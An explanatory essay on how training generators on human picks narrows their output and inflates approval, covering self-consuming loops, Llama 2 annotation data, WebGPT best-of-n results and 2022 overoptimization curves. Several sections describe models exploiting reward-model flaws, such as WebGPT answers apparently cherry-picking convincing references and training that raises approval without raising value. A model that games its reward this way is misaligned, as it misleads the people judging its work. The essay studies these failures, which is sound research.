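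These theorems describe an idealized loop in which everyone shares one reward, the generator learns the picks exactly, and all pictures come from a single pool, without prompts. A real generator responds to prompts, so it could draw every lighthouse dramatically and still draw plain kitchens. The theorems establish the direction in which selection pushes a generator, but not how far Midjourney or its competitors have moved.

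### Mixing in real pictures

Developers rarely train on picks alone. If a fixed share of each round's training data comes from a reference source, such as real photographs, the favored pictures can't take over completely. In the large-K lighthouse example, if half of every training set is real pictures, split evenly between dramatic and plain, the dramatic share settles at 68%, because the real pictures add plain lighthouses back every round. With only 10% real pictures, it settles at 93%.

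Ferbach and colleagues prove two general versions of this. The average of exp(r) stays above its level in the reference data, so people's choices still have an effect. The generator also stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data if picks make up less than 1/K of the training set. With grids of four, this second guarantee applies only when picks make up less than a quarter of the training set. The example shows that a mixture with a much larger share of picks can still settle, though further from the reference data.

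The protection also depends on the reference pictures not including generated ones that people have already picked. A developer who collects "real" images from today's web will gather some of these.

Ferbach and colleagues tried the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Their generator was trained on 50,000 of these pictures. In each round it produced 50,000 new ones, and they kept 2,500 through simulated choices. The reward for these choices came from a program that recognizes the ten classes, with no people involved.

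When the reward was the program's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, the generator produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. This result mainly confirms the theorem. A second test, in which the reward was the program's confidence in its answer, whatever the class, is more relevant to approval error. The researchers had not asked for more of any class, but the class shares still grew steadily more unequal because the program is more confident about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

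### When the people choosing disagree

A single shared reward is the least realistic part of the model, and several later papers replace it. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a random term to each picture's reward to represent differences between raters and each rater's own inconsistency. Variety is still lost in a loop that trains only on picked pictures, because the pictures with the highest average of exp(reward) across raters come to dominate.

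They also prove that this outcome is fragile. Two types of lighthouse both survive if their rewards are exactly equal, but if one's reward becomes even slightly higher, it eventually displaces the other. The fragility disappears if the share of training data from a reference source exceeds 1 − 1/K, which is three-quarters for grids of four.

Zhao and colleagues draw the random term separately for each picture. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, instead have one consistent taste judge the whole set, and this changes the result. With probability q, the person choosing has reward r₁, and otherwise r₂. For very large K, each round gives

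new share = old share × (q × exp(r₁)/average of exp(r₁) + (1 − q) × exp(r₂)/average of exp(r₂))

As plain lighthouses become rare, the average of exp(r₂) falls for people who like them, so those people pick each remaining one more often. Falahati and colleagues prove that both types can survive without any real data, as long as the two tastes favor clearly different pictures and the original generator produces both kinds. If the tastes hardly overlap, the final shares approach q and 1 − q. In that ideal case, the result matches a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, with each party weighted by its influence.

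The result depends heavily on how far the tastes differ. Suppose 70% of users give dramatic lighthouses an exp(r) of 9 and plain ones 1, while the other 30% do the reverse. The formula then leads to 75% dramatic and 25% plain. With a 2 in place of the 9, the plain lighthouses disappear.

A grid of four represents minority tastes less well than a very large grid, because it may not contain the type of picture a user prefers. Suppose users always pick their favorite type when the grid contains it, and 20% of them prefer plain lighthouses. Once plain lighthouses are rare, a grid seldom has more than one, so each has about a 20% chance of being picked. The average picture in a grid of four has a 25% chance, so the plain type's share of the output shrinks every round until it is gone. If 30% of users prefer plain lighthouses, the type survives, but with only about 12% of the output.

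Personalization can keep people with different tastes from competing over the output of one shared generator, because those who like plain lighthouses can have their own version. But the four pictures each user sees may then become less varied and closer to that user's earlier choices.

People don't always pick the picture they prefer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that pays people to choose bad pictures on a rival's platform. The effect depends on the covariance, across the generator's pictures, between the true reward and the hostile one that guides the paid choices. If the two tend to rise together, the average true reward still increases. If they tend to move in opposite directions, the average true reward may oscillate or stay away from its maximum.

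Adding real data does not restore the guarantee. Wei and Zhang's lower bound on the reward then falls below the level in the real data, so harm is possible but not proven. Their formula also has the same form as the one for two sincere tastes, so paid saboteurs who choose plain lighthouses affect training in the same way as voters who love plain lighthouses. A platform that filters out unusual voters to stop sabotage may therefore also remove a minority's picks.

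### Preferences that follow the generator

People's tastes may also change as they look at generated pictures. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the loop. They represent taste as a list of weights on a picture's features, and a picture's reward is how well its features match the weights. After each round, taste moves a fraction d of the way toward the generator's average output:

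new taste = (1 − d) × old taste + d × average features of the new pictures

If people's taste is fixed, the pictures they like best win however rare they are at first, but if taste can change, the outcome also depends on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that when a model is trained only on pictures people picked, any kind of picture can become the only kind it produces, provided that kind starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and people's taste, and no other kind has the same features. By then people's taste has changed to match, so their approval doesn't show that anything is missing.

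With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same final state from any start. At the main experiments' setting for how decisively people choose, the proof guarantees this only if people picked fewer than about one in ten billion of the training pictures. This condition is extremely conservative, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

Their simulations suggest that far less reference data is enough. They ran 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, again with a program in place of people. When the simulated taste initially favored only airplanes, they rose from about 10% of the output to over 95%. When it initially favored only cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. With 90% real pictures in each training set, the classes stayed nearly equal with either initial taste.

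These runs are weak evidence about the effect of changing taste, because taste moved only 1% of the way in each round and began so one-sided that a fixed taste would have led to the same collapse. Varying d mainly changed how quickly taste moved. Wei and colleagues cite other evidence that people's preferences do follow AI output, including findings that biased AI writing assistants shifted their users' opinions.

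The researchers also looked for a cheaper way to protect variety than adding real pictures of every kind. They treated four classes as expensive to collect and set a target of at least 8% of the output for each. Evenly mixed real data, at half of each training set, left all four classes below the target after 20 rounds. A reference set chosen to favor those classes kept all four above it with only a third of the training data. The reference set cost about 7% more than the even mix that failed, and about a third less than an even mix that succeeded with 80% real data.

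### Lost variety in preference-tuned image models

None of these papers tracks a commercial generator as it is repeatedly trained on its users' picks. The evidence on a single round of preference tuning is more direct.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured how tuning on human preferences affects variety in the output of FLUX.1 Dev, an image generator. They use the term "preference mode collapse" for when this tuning leaves a generator with a few high-scoring looks. They compared versions of FLUX tuned with different methods to score well on HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on people's choices between images.

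The paper measures variety with its own benchmark of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts, and kinds of light and color. In the table, lower scores are better for faces, and higher scores are better for the rest.

| Version of FLUX | Reward from HPS-v2.1 | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Light and color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
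| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align (proposed fix) | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two versions with the highest reward lost variety on every measure. Flow-GRPO's style score fell by three-quarters. Both versions produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and failed to produce dark or black-and-white pictures when prompted. SRPO kept or improved variety on three of the four measures, but its reward ended below the original's. Preference tuning therefore doesn't always reduce a generator's variety, but in this comparison the versions whose reward rose most also lost the most variety.

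The benchmark tests whether a generator can still produce variety on request, not how much four pictures from the same prompt differ. Losing that ability is arguably worse for the user than getting four similar pictures. Someone who dislikes all four lighthouses can normally ask for a plainer one, but a generator that has lost this ability may return another four glossy ones.

Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward model, HPS-v2.1, which gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures that people would rate lower. In one example, the generator produced an oily, overworked image from a prompt for minimalism. The reward model gave it a high score and a human gave it a low one. The researchers noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the reward for such pictures.

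D²-Align turns this observation into a general correction. HPS-v2.1 converts the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers and scores how closely the two lists point in the same direction. D²-Align first learns an adjustment to the prompt's list while leaving the generator unchanged, which works like adding a well-chosen word to the prompt. It then freezes the adjustment and trains the generator on the corrected score. The resulting generator beat the original FLUX on all four measures of variety and had the best win rate in a study with human judges.

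The same team designed the fix and the benchmark, so an independent test of variety would be useful. A simpler change also gives part of the benefit. When the researchers combined HPS-v2.1 with a second score for how well a picture matches its prompt, Flow-GRPO's style score rose from 0.044 to 0.133, still below the original's 0.179. Both remedies address the reward model's errors about people's preferences, but not errors in the preferences themselves.

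## Llama 2 annotators comparing answers from models trained on their earlier picks

The theory in the previous section predicts that a generator's outputs become harder to choose between as a developer keeps training it on people's picks. Meta saw something similar in 2023 while turning its language model Llama 2 into a chatbot. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company collected comparisons every week and repeatedly trained new models on them.

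Each annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and picked one, with no option to reject both. The annotator then rated the chosen answer against the other as "significantly better," "better," "slightly better," or "negligibly better / unsure." To keep the answers diverse, Meta took them from two different versions of the model and varied the amount of randomness.

Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in fourteen weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Meta trained reward models on these picks and used them to improve the chatbot. For most of the project, it generated several answers to each prompt with the latest model and trained the next model to imitate the highest-scoring ones, adding reinforcement learning later. Annotators then compared answers from the improved models, because a reward model that has seen only older answers can misjudge newer ones.

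The third version of the chatbot was trained only on answers from the second, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which Touvron and colleagues say solved the problem.

Over the 14 batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" verdicts rose sharply, while the share of "significantly better" verdicts fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models improving, since it is hard to choose between two equally good answers. But other changes could also have made annotators less sure of their choices. Meta asked them to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and it kept hiring new annotators. The average answer also grew from about 160 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there was more text to compare.

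### What the reward models learned from close choices

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then tested them on comparisons it had kept out of training. The table gives each model's accuracy on its own kind of comparison, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Annotator's verdict | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
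| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, the reward models did little better than guessing. Annotators also agreed with one another less on these pairs, so the picks themselves are part of the problem. Meta tried training the helpfulness model to score the two answers further apart when the annotator's preference was strong. In the version with the widest gaps, accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on the closest pairs stayed at about 54%.

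For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which the annotator had called the chosen answer "significantly better" or "better." It also made the prompts harder as the model improved, and encouraged annotators to edit the answer they had picked, so they could express a preference that neither original answer satisfied.

### Why near-duplicates teach so little

Suppose a developer wants to know how much people care about one trait of an answer, such as how many examples it gives. Let w be the weight people put on the trait and d the difference in the trait between answers A and B. If the answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry model gives

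p = P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w × d))

Fisher information is a standard measure of how much an observation helps to estimate an unknown quantity. It starts from how fast the log-probability of what the observer saw changes as w changes. If A wins, the rate is d(1 − p), and if B wins, it is −dp. The information is the average of the squared rate:

p × d²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × d²p² = p(1 − p)d²

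The factor p(1 − p) is largest when both choices are equally likely, but near-duplicates also have a tiny d, which the formula squares. The table shows how these two effects balance when w is 1.

| Difference d | Chance that A wins | Information about w | Picks needed to match one pick at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.0099 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 7 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 1 |
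| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 93 |

A developer needs about 42 choices between near-duplicates (d = 0.2) to learn as much as from one choice between clearly different answers (d = 2). If people did not care about the trait, A would win 50% of the time whatever the difference. The developer therefore has to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50% when d is 0.2, which takes many more choices than distinguishing 88% from 50% when d is 2.

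Information is highest at a difference of about 2.4, where A wins 92% of the time. Beyond that, the outcome becomes so certain that it reveals little about the exact weight. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result shows little about how good either player is. They recommend that annotators compare answers with moderate differences in reward. In their tests of eight ways to select pairs, two methods based on Fisher information performed better overall than the other six, which included selecting the pairs closest to 50-50.

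These calculations concern a trait that many answers share, and a reward model has to learn about such traits. If the developer only wants to know the score gap between these two answers, the d² drops out and a pick is most informative when the answers are evenly matched.

A choice can also be close because large differences cancel out. Suppose one answer has more examples and the other is easier to read, each by 2, and people weigh both traits at 1. People are then equally likely to pick either answer, but if the developer already knows one weight, a single pick gives 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit of information about the other, more than twice as much as the clear choice in the table. Meta's rating scale puts both kinds of close pair in the same category, so discarding close pairs also removes those that show how people trade one quality against another.

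### Picks that the developer could have predicted

A pick also teaches little if the developer already knew what it would be. Information theory measures this in bits. For a choice between two answers, the unpredictability of the pick is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A choice has 1 bit of unpredictability if it is 50-50 to the observer, 0.29 bits if the observer can predict it with 95% confidence, and 0.08 bits at 99%. On average, the observer can learn no more than this about the chooser's interests from the pick, and often learns less because some of the unpredictability is chance. The average amount learned is the choice's unpredictability minus the part that would remain if the observer knew the chooser's interests exactly.

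If a person is equally likely to want more examples or fewer, so that w is either 1 or −1, then either answer is equally likely to win and the pick has one bit of unpredictability. When the answers differ by 2, the pick provides 0.47 bits of information about which kind of person is choosing. When they differ by 0.2, it provides 0.007 bits, and the rest of the unpredictability is due to chance.

Once a model has been trained on many picks, a person who makes the same choice as the earlier annotators tells the developer almost nothing new. After 1,000 clear choices with d at 2, the total Fisher information is 420 and the typical error in the estimate of w is 1/√420, or about 0.05. One more pick of the same kind reduces this error by only 0.05%. Rafailov and colleagues' formula also recovers the reward from the tuned generator's probabilities, so the generator already contains a prediction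 of the choice.

Meta's reward models were far from this point on the close pairs, where they predicted about 55% of picks correctly. That left almost a full bit per pick unpredictable. Some of that unpredictability could come from real preferences the models had not learned, and some could be chance. Asking the same people again is one way to separate the two.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their own preferences. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. When the original preference was "much better," they picked the same side in 34 of 46 cases, or 73.9%. When it was "slightly better," they did so in 17 of 29, or 58.6%. Picking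 a side at random both times would produce a match in half of the cases.

With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74% for slight preferences and from about 60% to 84% for strong ones. These ranges overlap, so the test does not firmly establish a difference. The researchers had also selected pairs that differed substantially, so people might be less consistent when choosing between near-duplicates. The researchers dropped the slight preferences before training and testing their own reward model, as Meta had done for Llama 3.

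### Choosing options that make the pick informative

Discarding close pairs after people have judged them wastes the annotators' time, so a developer may want to avoid such pairs from the start. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried this for ranking models in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* They used the probabilities that two models gave to their own words to calculate how much their answers to the same prompt differed. People then judged the most different pairs first. Among the most different fifth of pairs, ties were up to 54% less common than in a random sample. One useful prompt asked for a sentence with "kitchen," "sit" and "table." One model described a man sitting at a table in a kitchen, while the other described the kitchen itself sitting at the table.

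Annotators are paid to make comparisons, but an ordinary user wants a good answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under certain conditions, the best set of options to show a user is also the set that reveals most about what the user wants, so a product does not have to show worse options to learn more.

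In this theorem, the "best" set is the one from which the user's pick has the highest expected value. It can differ from a set of individually strong options. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) illustrates this with a laptop example in which half of the customers are video editors who care only about speed and half are travelers who care only about battery life.

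| Laptop | Value to an editor | Value to a traveler | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Fairly fast | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fairly long-lasting | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Longest-lasting | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |

The two middle laptops have the highest averages, but a customer choosing between them gets a value of only 0.6, while every customer gets 1 when choosing between the fastest and the longest-lasting. If customers never make mistakes, their choice from either pair also reveals which kind of customer they are. If they make Bradley-Terry choices with noise that the paper calls mild, their choice reveals this correctly only 62% of the time for the middle pair, against 99% for the fastest and longest-lasting. A generator that favors the highest average approval tends to offer the middle pair.

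The theorem holds exactly if people always pick the option they value most. It also holds if they pick each of the other options with the same small probability, provided the seller may show fewer options than the maximum. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the best set to offer is only close to the best set to ask about. For two options, the shortfall is at most the difference in value at which people would pick the better option 57% of the time. When choices are extremely noisy, the best pair to offer and the best pair to ask about can differ.

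Viappiani and Boutilier also measure information by how much it improves the next recommendation to the same user, and they look only one question ahead. A set could be the best question by their measure without revealing the most bits or being the best start to a long series of questions. The seller also needs a good idea of how customers' tastes vary, and products that suit each taste. A reward model that gives each answer one score for everyone doesn't show how tastes vary. Meta also had a different aim, because it used annotators' picks to improve a chatbot for other people.

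### When a tie means that either answer will do

Meta's own explanation for the rise in close verdicts is hopeful. If both answers are excellent, the annotator can't go far wrong, and there is little left to teach. Viappiani and Boutilier's numbers support this. At a fairly high level of noise, a person choosing between options worth 1 and 0.99 picks the worse one about 49% of the time but loses only 0.005 on average. When the options are worth 0.66 and 0.33, the person picks the worse one only 27% of the time but loses 0.09 on average.

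This argument depends on the answers really being close in value, which a near-even split of picks does not establish. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are close from pairs whose difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error may be much worse than a correct one, but an annotator in a hurry may not notice. In Xing's model, the odds of a pick depend on the true gap in value multiplied by the attention people give to it:

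log(p / (1 − p)) = default + attention × true gap

Here p is the chance of picking the better answer, and the default covers influences such as which answer comes first. With no default, a true gap of 0.2 with full attention (1) produces a 55% win rate, and so does a gap of 2 with attention at 0.1. The picks look the same in both cases, but the answers are close enough to be interchangeable only in the first. For a given gap, cutting attention to a tenth also means it takes roughly 100 times as many picks to find out which answer is better.

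Hidden differences can lead a reward model to rank answers incorrectly. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. People prefer A to B 52% of the time and A to C 55%, because A's advantages are hard to see. They prefer B to C 75% of the time, because that difference is obvious. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair comes up equally often, B wins more comparisons overall than A, and a Bradley-Terry reward model gives B the highest score.

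Xing found that votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, contain cycles that no single set of scores can reproduce. These cycles fit a model in which attention varies from pair to pair, but voters with different tastes could also produce them. In a separate set of visual comparisons, the time people took to decide gave information about the size of the difference that a single pick did not, so a developer who records only the pick loses that information.

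As training continues, differences that annotators miss may also make up a larger share of those that remain. A reward model learns most easily from flaws that annotators notice, so training should remove those first. By the fourteenth batch, some answers that annotators found equally good may have differed mainly in ways they had never noticed. The Llama 2 data cannot confirm this, because they record what annotators preferred, not whether a closer look would have changed their minds. If this did happen, the close verdicts masked approval error, and more picks from equally hurried annotators would not have removed it.

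### What the pick leaves out

A pick between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores, so two terrible answers can produce the same data as two excellent ones. The pick therefore doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable.

In Meta's safety comparisons, annotators also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% of these pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the remaining 18%, the annotator preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one, because Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred the unsafe answer. The annotators were trying to provoke bad answers, so the 35% does not show how often both answers would be unsafe in ordinary use. But without the labels, Meta could not have known that more than a third of the preferred answers were unsafe.

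Chatbot Arena lets voters express this kind of dissatisfaction. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad." Companies also test unreleased models there. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models whose versions stayed fixed, so they could track how people judged the same pair over time.

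| Votes on the same pair of models, January to August 2024 | Average | Change per month |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.2% | +1.91 points |
| Tie | 19.3% | +0.05 points |
| One answer wins | 63.5% | −1.96 points |
| Stronger model's share of those wins | 66.5% | 0.00 points |

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month over the whole period, but when people did pick an answer, they chose the stronger model as often as before. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023 and fell during the first months, but few people were voting then and the site had few models.

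Harder prompts or harsher new voters could have caused the rise. Chen and colleagues found an increase of 1.30 points a month even on easy, single-question prompts in English. Voters tracked by network address for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first vote. Most likely, people's standards rose as they got used to better chatbots. The public data contain no prompts or answers, however, so the researchers could not compare verdicts on identical text. They also cannot tell whether voters wanted better answers or had learned to spot more flaws.

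The models on the site improved over the same period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A developer who looked only at which model won would have seen steady progress and missed that people were rejecting both answers about as often as before.

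Chen and colleagues suggest asking annotators in every comparison which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. They also recommend including some unchanged models, because the trend in votes on those models can be used to correct for rising standards. For helpfulness, Meta's annotators recorded only which answer they preferred and how strongly. The growing share of close verdicts on helpfulness pairs could therefore reflect two good answers, as Meta believed, or two answers that disappointed the annotator equally.

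## WebGPT, trained and filtered with the same model of human preference

When someone picks from a tuned chatbot's answers, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the training and how much from the pick. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that tests training alone, picking alone, and both together. OpenAI ran one in 2021 with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser.

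The model described in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) read web pages as plain text and issued commands such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. It then wrote an answer of about a paragraph, with references. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five," a forum on Reddit. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 examples of people researching and answering questions. People also made about 21,500 comparisons between answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on most of these.

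OpenAI used this reward model in two ways. It trained the imitation model with reinforcement learning (RL) to write answers that score well. It also tried best-of-n, where the reward model acted as a second selector by picking the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 complete answers to each question. People judged only the final answers.

People preferred the largest imitation model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, and the RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these are gaps of 0.75 and 0.32. If the gaps had added together, people would have preferred answers produced with both methods to the imitation model's about 75% of the time. But RL gave no clear benefit when combined with best-of-n, and OpenAI left it out of the models it evaluated in full. People preferred answers from the best of these models, which used best-of-64,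 to answers by the people who had supplied the training examples 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that RL and best-of-n optimize against the same reward model, and both can exploit its flaws. The second is that RL lowers the generator's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different outputs, so repeated attempts vary less. The experiment does not show how much each contributes.

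This result also doesn't show that picking among answers is better than training in general. Best-of-64 needs 64 attempts for every question, which lets the model visit many more websites. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from the imitation model, with and without best-of-n, so RL may have been more likely to exploit its errors.

All these percentages measure approval. Labelers had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, and Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick references that labelers will find convincing. If both selections favored such answers, that would appear as success in the win rates.

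### What two selections add to value and to error

To see how value and error can build up, let V be an answer's value and E its approval error, so that its approval is V + E. Suppose that among the original generator's answers, V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

Training with β at 1 multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(V + E). For a normal distribution with variance 1, this raises the mean by 1 and leaves the spread unchanged. Average value and average error therefore both rise to 1.

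Now someone picks the answer with the highest approval out of four. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Approval has a variance of 2, so the chosen answer's approval is on average 1.03 × √2, or 1.46, above the mean. Value and error have equal variance, so each accounts for half of that gain, or 0.73.

| | Average value | Average error |
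|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0 | 0 |
| After training | 1 | 1 |
| Then best of 4, picked by approval | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Then best of 4, picked by a judge with independent errors | 1.73 | 1 |
| If training gives every answer an approval of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Then best of 4, picked by approval | 1 | 1 |
| Then best of 4, picked by a judge with independent errors | 1.42 | 0.58 |

The judge in the table sees V plus a private error that also has variance 1 but is unrelated to E. When the answers still differ in approval, this judge's pick gains as much value as the approval-based pick without increasing E.

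In the last three rows, training has left all the answers equally likable. Their value V still varies, with a variance of 1/2, but answers with more value have correspondingly less error, so picking by approval is a random draw. The judge with independent errors still gains 1.03 × 0.5 / √1.5, or 0.42, in value, and error falls by the same amount because the two must add up to 2. A second selector who makes different mistakes is therefore useful even when one who makes the same mistakes can't improve the choice any further.

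The example assumes that training follows the reweighting formula exactly, that the four answers are independent draws, and that value and error vary equally. It also sets β to 1. If β were 0.5, training would add 2 to both the average value and the average error, while choosing among the four answers would still add only 0.73 to each.

In this example the gains from training and picking add up in full, because reweighting a normal distribution doesn't narrow it. WebGPT's gains did not add up, so at least one of the example's assumptions must have failed there. One explanation is lower entropy, which would bring the answers closer to the equal-approval case. The other is that both methods exploit the reward model's flaws, which requires errors that behave worse than normally distributed ones.

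Even normally distributed errors make a pick look better than it is. The pick from four answers appears to be 1.46 better than average but is only 0.73 better. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) apply it to best-of-n in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The more answers a scorer chooses among, the more likely the winner's score is to greatly overstate its quality. With normally distributed errors, the winner is still better than a random answer.

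### What rare, large errors change

Suppose instead that most answers have no approval error, but one in a thousand has a quirk that adds 10 to its approval and nothing to its value. This is a simple stand-in for heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

| Answers to choose from | Value of the pick, normal errors | Value of the pick, rare large errors | Approval of the pick, rare large errors |
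|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 2.20 | 2.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 | 7.69 |

With a few answers, the pick is better than under normal errors because the quirk hardly ever appears. With a thousand, the quirk appears 63% of the time, and an answer with it is then always picked. By that point, value is well below its level at 64 answers, though approval is still rising.

Training can do worse than picking when the tail is truly heavy. The average of exp(E) is then infinite, so the reweighting formula no longer describes any generator. By moving a little probability to ever more extreme errors, training can raise approval without limit while barely increasing KL divergence and leaving value unchanged. Khalaf and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues (2024), who show that the KL penalty doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

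### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured such a rise and fall, called overoptimization, in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this model compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then used RL and best-of-n to produce answers that the smaller models scored highly. As they optimized further, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

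The large model's score followed two simple formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and original generators:

best-of-n: score = d × (a − b × d)

RL: score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Under the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

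Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, is about 0.8 for four answers and 3.2 for 60,000. Choosing from 15,000 times as many answers moves the result only about four times as far from the original generator. By this measure, a person who picks from four drafts applies very little optimization pressure, regardless of how the model was trained beforehand.

Optimization could reach higher quality with larger reward models and more training comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also saw similar curves on WebGPT's task, which makes the first of WebGPT's two explanations more plausible.

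Independent, normally distributed errors can't make quality fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Collecting fresh comparisons as the generator changes should therefore help. Gao and colleagues calculate from their RL formula that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final score. The ordinary loss from noisy scores would remain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested such rounds in simulation. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after the third.

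All of these experiments treat the large reward model as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the further gap between what people choose and what they actually want.

### Whether filtering is safer than training

Best-of-n only filters answers that the generator already writes, so some researchers consider it safer than RL. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck (2022) doubted that RLHF was any worse than filtering, and a long argument followed in the comments on the AI Alignment Forum.

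The commenter davidad assumed that raters prefer an impressive fabrication to "I don't know." In text written by people, passages that sound well reasoned tend to be coherent and agree with other sources. Davidad argued that filtering preserves this connection because it selects among samples of such text, while RL can break it by teaching the generator only to sound impressive.

Erik Jenner offered an example that fits the calculation above. Picking the best of 1,000 answers by approval raises approval by about 4.6, and half of that gain is value. Training could reach the same approval by raising only E, which would not improve value.

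Buck replied that RL with a KL penalty reweights the generator's answers by reward, so there is no general reason to expect more trouble from it than from best-of-n. In the normal example, exact reweighting splits the gain evenly between value and error. The disagreement is partly about whether real training comes close to this ideal. Sam Marks described a model with separate skills for being truthful, being persuasive and being both. Training might make the model rely entirely on the skill that earns approval most easily, which could be persuasion without truthfulness. Paul Christiano answered that under a KL penalty this can happen only if the model cannot represent the better solution.

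Filtering has a clearer advantage when reward errors are rare and large. LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence that wrongly gets 100,000. If all the sentences start out equally likely, keeping only those with rewards above 99 leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of the bad sentence. Under the reweighting formula, β has to exceed about 7,200 to keep the bad sentence below half of the output. Then an ordinary sentence with a reward of 100 becomes only 1.4% more likely relative to one with a reward of 0, so training achieves almost nothing. Capping the rewards at 100 would avoid the problem.

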